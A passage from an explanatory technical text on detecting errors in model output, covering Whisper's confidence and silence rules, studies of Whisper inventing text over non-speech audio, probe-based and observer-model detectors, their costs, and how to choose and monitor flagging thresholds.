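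The same difference explains why Kirin's probe didn't help once several answers to each puzzle were complete. Adding it to a baseline that used the answers' agreement, lengths and probabilities made no measurable difference in choosing which answers to accept. Among the unanimous answers, the probe could still partly separate correct from wrong ones, with an AUROC of 0.69, similar to Wang's probes on FinQA. But only 36 of those 1,855 answers were wrong, so there were very few errors to detect.

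## Use in running systems

In a benchmark, an error score only has to rank answers, but a running system must use the score to choose between printing the text, trying again and withholding the text. Whisper, the speech recognizer that OpenAI released in September 2022, does all three. Its encoder processes 30 seconds of audio at a time, and its decoder generates the transcript.

### Whisper's rules

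Whisper's code computes three numbers for each 30-second window. One is the mean log-probability of the written tokens. Another is the compression ratio, the length of the text divided by its length after compression with zlib. The last is the no-speech probability, which the model gives to a special token meaning that nobody is speaking. With the default settings in the code from OpenAI (2022), the procedure is:

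1. Write the transcript at temperature 0.
2. If the mean log-probability is below −1 or the compression ratio is above 2.4, write it again at temperature 0.2. Keep raising the temperature by 0.2 until an attempt passes or the temperature reaches 1. The last attempt stands even if it fails.
3. If the no-speech probability is above 0.6, drop the window as silent, unless the mean log-probability is above −1.

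A mean log-probability of −1 corresponds to a geometric mean token probability of 0.37. The compression test detects repeated text from a decoder stuck in a loop, which this limit misses because the decoder gives that text high log-probabilities. Repeated text compresses well. For example, a 49-character sentence written ten times in a row has a compression ratio of about 8.

The sample output in OpenAI's *Create transcription* is the sentence "The beach was a popular spot on a hot summer day", with a temperature of 0, a mean log-probability of −0.286 (a geometric mean probability of 0.75) and a compression ratio of 1.24. The formula gives a ratio below 1 for this sentence alone, but both values are far below 2.4. The first attempt therefore passes both tests. The silence rule wouldn't remove the sentence even if the no-speech probability were 0.99, because −0.286 is above −1.

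Suppose instead that the mean log-probability is −1.3 and the no-speech probability is 0.7. The original code tries up to five higher temperatures and drops the window if the last attempt is still below −1. OpenAI's *Avoid computing higher temperatures on no_speech segments* later skipped these retries, because the no-speech probability doesn't depend on sampling. At first, it also skipped them when only the compression test had failed. Repetitive text with a mean log-probability above −1 over a silent passage was then not retried, and the silence rule still kept it. OpenAI's *Bugfix* limited the shortcut to windows that fail the log-probability test.

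*Robust Speech Recognition via Large-Scale Weak Supervision*, the paper that introduced Whisper, measures the effect of each rule on seven sets of long recordings. With beam search, which tracks several candidate transcripts at once, the average word error rate was 10.6%. Adding the retries changed none of the seven published figures. Adding the silence rule lowered the average to 10.2%, with the largest improvement on talk show clips (from 5.71% to 4.61%). The paper calls the rules a workaround and says Whisper still sometimes writes text unrelated to the audio.

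### Invented text that still passes

In *Whisper Hallucination Detection and Mitigation via Hidden Representation Steering and Sparse AutoEncoders*, Aparin, Popov and colleagues (2026) ran about 27,000 clips without speech through two Whisper models at temperature 0. The silence rule failed to remove 72.6% of the clips for the small model and 86.9% for large-v3. The researchers counted every clip that passed the rule and didn't separately check the text produced. They explain that invented text often has a high mean log-probability while the no-speech probability stays low, so neither condition for dropping the clip is met.

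Lowering Whisper's no-speech threshold below the default helps little. *Reducing Hallucinated Transcripts in Whisper via Hallucination Space Projection* (2026) reports that Whisper invented text for 47.2% of non-speech clips at the default threshold of 0.6 and for 46.0% at 0.5, averaged over three sound collections. Raising the threshold to 0.9 increased the rate to 72.4%, so the default setting prevents a good deal of invented text. The rate at the default varied from 21% to 76% between the collections.

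Invented text is much rarer when someone is speaking. *How to Reduce Whisper Hallucination* (2026) summarizes a 2024 study by Koenecke and colleagues, who transcribed more than 13,000 clips from AphasiaBank, a collection of recordings for research on the language disorder aphasia. About 1% of the transcripts contained whole phrases or sentences that nobody had said. Of these, 38% were harmful, for example because they added violence or implied false authority.

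Whisper's confidence in such text probably comes from its training data, which was 680,000 hours of internet audio with whatever transcripts came with it. If silence or music often had the same caption, Whisper was trained to give that caption a high probability, as with "Sydney" in the earlier example. Consistent with this explanation, *Investigation of Whisper ASR Hallucinations Induced by Non-Speech Audio* (2025) found that two phrases made up about 35% of all inventions on non-speech audio, and the ten most common outputs made up more than half. Filtering out a list of known phrases can therefore remove many inventions without using probabilities, but it will also delete some phrases that a speaker really said.

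Other remedies change the model's computation. Aparin and colleagues cut the rate for large-v3 from 86.9% to 27.3% by shifting the encoder's hidden states away from a pattern typical of clips that pass the silence rule. *Calm-Whisper* (2025) reports that fine-tuning reduced invented text on non-speech audio by over 80%.

### What commercial interfaces return

Users of OpenAI's hosted Whisper model can apply their own thresholds, because the interface returns all three numbers for each segment. As of April 2026, OpenAI's *Transcriptions* also listed token log-probabilities for gpt-4o-transcribe and gpt-4o-mini-transcribe, but not for the version that labels speakers. The response includes the log-probability of each transcribed token but not those of the alternatives, so users can't compute the entropy. The same page advises treating a segment as silent if its no-speech probability is above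 1.0 and its mean log-probability is below −1, but a probability can't exceed 1, so this rule would never mark a segment as silent.

As Artefact's examples of OpenAI and Anthropic showed, access to log-probabilities from text models depends on the provider, the model and its settings. If a provider returns them only with reasoning switched off, a user who wants reasoning gets none for the reasoning or the answer, and only whoever runs the model can use methods such as DeepConf's early stopping. Shapiro and colleagues write that most interfaces return at most 20 candidates per token, though this is their remark and not a provider's commitment. A limit of ten would make little difference to their detector, which had a macro-F1 of 0.658 with ten candidates and 0.670 with twenty. Because access can change with a new model, a team should send a test request before it builds a detector that relies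 on log-probabilities.

Someone who receives only text can still measure agreement between samples, ask the model how confident it is, check for repetition with the compression ratio test used in Whisper, or run the answer through an open model.

### Observer models

In *Grounding Probes*, Rathmayr, Kovács and Recski (2026) call such a reader an observer. It receives the source passages, the question and the finished answer in one forward pass and generates no text. They average its middle-layer states over the answer's tokens, reduce the average to 512 numbers and apply a logistic regression probe. They trained the probe on 15,090 labelled responses from RAGTruth and tested it on 2,700 others, written by six models.

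With observer models of 3 to 14 billion parameters, the probes reached an AUROC of 0.879 to 0.894 on RAGTruth. Hussain and Kantarcioglu had called this dataset unsolved for hidden-state detectors after tests on 500 answers, so the difference may be largely due to training data. The pooled AUROC somewhat overstates how well the probes detect errors, because the six models' error rates ranged from about 10% to over 50% and a probe can score higher by recognizing the style of an unreliable model. Answer length alone also had an AUROC of 0.712 on the question-answering part. On summaries, where length was almost useless as a predictor, the probes still reached 0.770 to 0.838.

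When asked whether any part of the response lacked support, the same observers achieved AUROCs of only 0.418 to 0.728. This comparison doesn't isolate what the hidden states contain, because the probe was trained on thousands of labelled examples and the observers were given none with the question.

An observer's hidden states provide evidence about the text but not about how the writer produced it. Suppose one model writes "Lyon" with a probability of 0.24 and another with 0.95. Because the answers are identical, the observer computes the same vector for both and cannot detect the difference in the writers' confidence. It can only compare the text with the supplied passages and with what it learned in training. It may have learned the same common misconception as the writer, and if a supplied passage is false, an answer that repeats it counts as supported.

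*Team eye-be-am at SHROOM-Visions* (Schwartz, 2026) also distinguishes a reviewing model from a generating one. Schwartz's detector, a fine-tuned 4-billion-parameter model, reads image descriptions by other, undisclosed models and marks the unsupported parts. On the hidden test set, its scores had a mean rank correlation of 0.454 with human annotations, compared with 0.355 for a model of about 400 billion parameters that he asked to list the errors.

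### What each signal costs

| Signal | Extra work per answer | Approximate time |
|---|---|---|
| Log-probability or entropy | Arithmetic on numbers the model already computed | 80 microseconds |
| Linear probe on recorded states | One inner product | Under 0.5 milliseconds |
| Observer, 3 billion parameters | One forward pass | 60 milliseconds |
| Observer, 14 billion parameters | One forward pass | 198 milliseconds |
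| Self-assessment, such as P(True) | One more forward pass through the writing model | Depends on its size |
| Agreement between samples | Five to ten generations | Seconds |

The first time is for the entropy production rate and comes from Moslonka and colleagues. The times for the probe and the observers come from Rathmayr and colleagues, who used one A100, a data-centre GPU. One forward pass over finished text takes much less time than writing it, since a 200-token answer takes about 200 passes to write.

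Real-time probes compute the inner product at every token. Any probe has to run at the numerical precision used in training. When Rathmayr and colleagues accidentally ran an observer at a different precision, the AUROC fell by 0.02 to 0.16.

Rathmayr and colleagues tested two ways of combining their probe with LettuceDetect, a classifier that reads only text. Averaging the two scores on every answer gave a higher F1 than replacing LettuceDetect's score with the probe's only on uncertain answers, though the second method could save computation by running the slower detector on fewer answers. The average had an AUROC of 0.924 with the largest observer, compared with 0.864 for LettuceDetect alone.

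### Choosing a threshold

Suppose a missed error costs *M* and a false alarm costs *F*. If an answer has a probability *p* of being wrong, releasing it costs *pM* on average, and flagging it costs (1 − *p*)*F*. Flagging is cheaper when

*p* > *F* / (*F* + *M*)

If a miss is 20 times as harmful as a false alarm, the threshold for flagging an answer is an error probability of 1/21, or about 5%. This requires a calibrated probability. For any other score, the operator can take a labelled sample of real answers, add up the harm from misses and false alarms at each possible threshold, and choose the threshold with the lowest total.

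Now take 1,000 answers, of which 10% are wrong, and a detector that catches 80% of the errors and flags 10% of the correct answers. It raises 80 true alarms and 90 false ones, so more than half of its alarms are false. It misses 20 errors, which leaves 2.4% of the 830 released answers wrong instead of 10%. Whether that is worthwhile depends on the costs, here in units of one false alarm:

| Cost of a miss | Flag nothing | Use the detector | Flag everything |
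|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 110 | 900 |
| 20 | 2,000 | 490 | 900 |
| 100 | 10,000 | 2,090 | 900 |

At this threshold, the detector is the best option only if a miss is between about 1.1 and 40 times as harmful as a false alarm. Below that range it is better to release every output, and above it to check every output.

This example also assumes a good detector. If its scores follow normal distributions with equal spread for right and wrong answers, catching 80% of errors at a 10% false-alarm rate requires an AUROC of 0.93. At an AUROC of 0.80, which is closer to many results on models' own answers, the detector would catch only 46 errors with the same 90 false alarms.

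As in the earlier SQuAD example, alarms are less reliable when errors are rarer. If only 1% of the 1,000 answers were wrong, the detector would raise 8 true alarms and 99 false ones. Rathmayr and colleagues saw this effect in their tests, where the largest observer's probe, at a threshold of 0.5, had an F1 of 0.763 over all six writing models but only about 0.40 on the two with error rates near 10%. At a 10% error rate, the detector in the example would have an F1 of 0.59.

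A threshold therefore needs checking again whenever the model or the mix of questions changes. Aparin and colleagues' two models passed the silence rule at very different rates, but in April 2026 documentation from Mintlify still listed Whisper's 2022 default thresholds of 2.4, −1 and 0.6.

### Evidence from live use

HALT, HaluNet and the Grounding Probe were all tested on benchmarks, where every answer is labeled. Whisper's rules run in real products, but the failure rates above come from collected recordings. None of these results measures how many errors a detector prevents in daily use, or how often reviewers start to ignore it because most of its alarms are false. A probe's success at screening requests for misuse wouldn't answer these questions either, because such a probe learns to recognize harmful requests rather than wrong answers.

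To measure a detector in live use, the operator has to review a random sample of the released answers as well as the alarms, because the errors the detector misses are among answers that nobody otherwise checks. In the example with 10% errors, a random sample of 200 of the 830 released answers would contain about five mistakes, but could easily contain two or eight by chance. A reliable estimate would need a much larger sample, which may take more work to review than the alarms.
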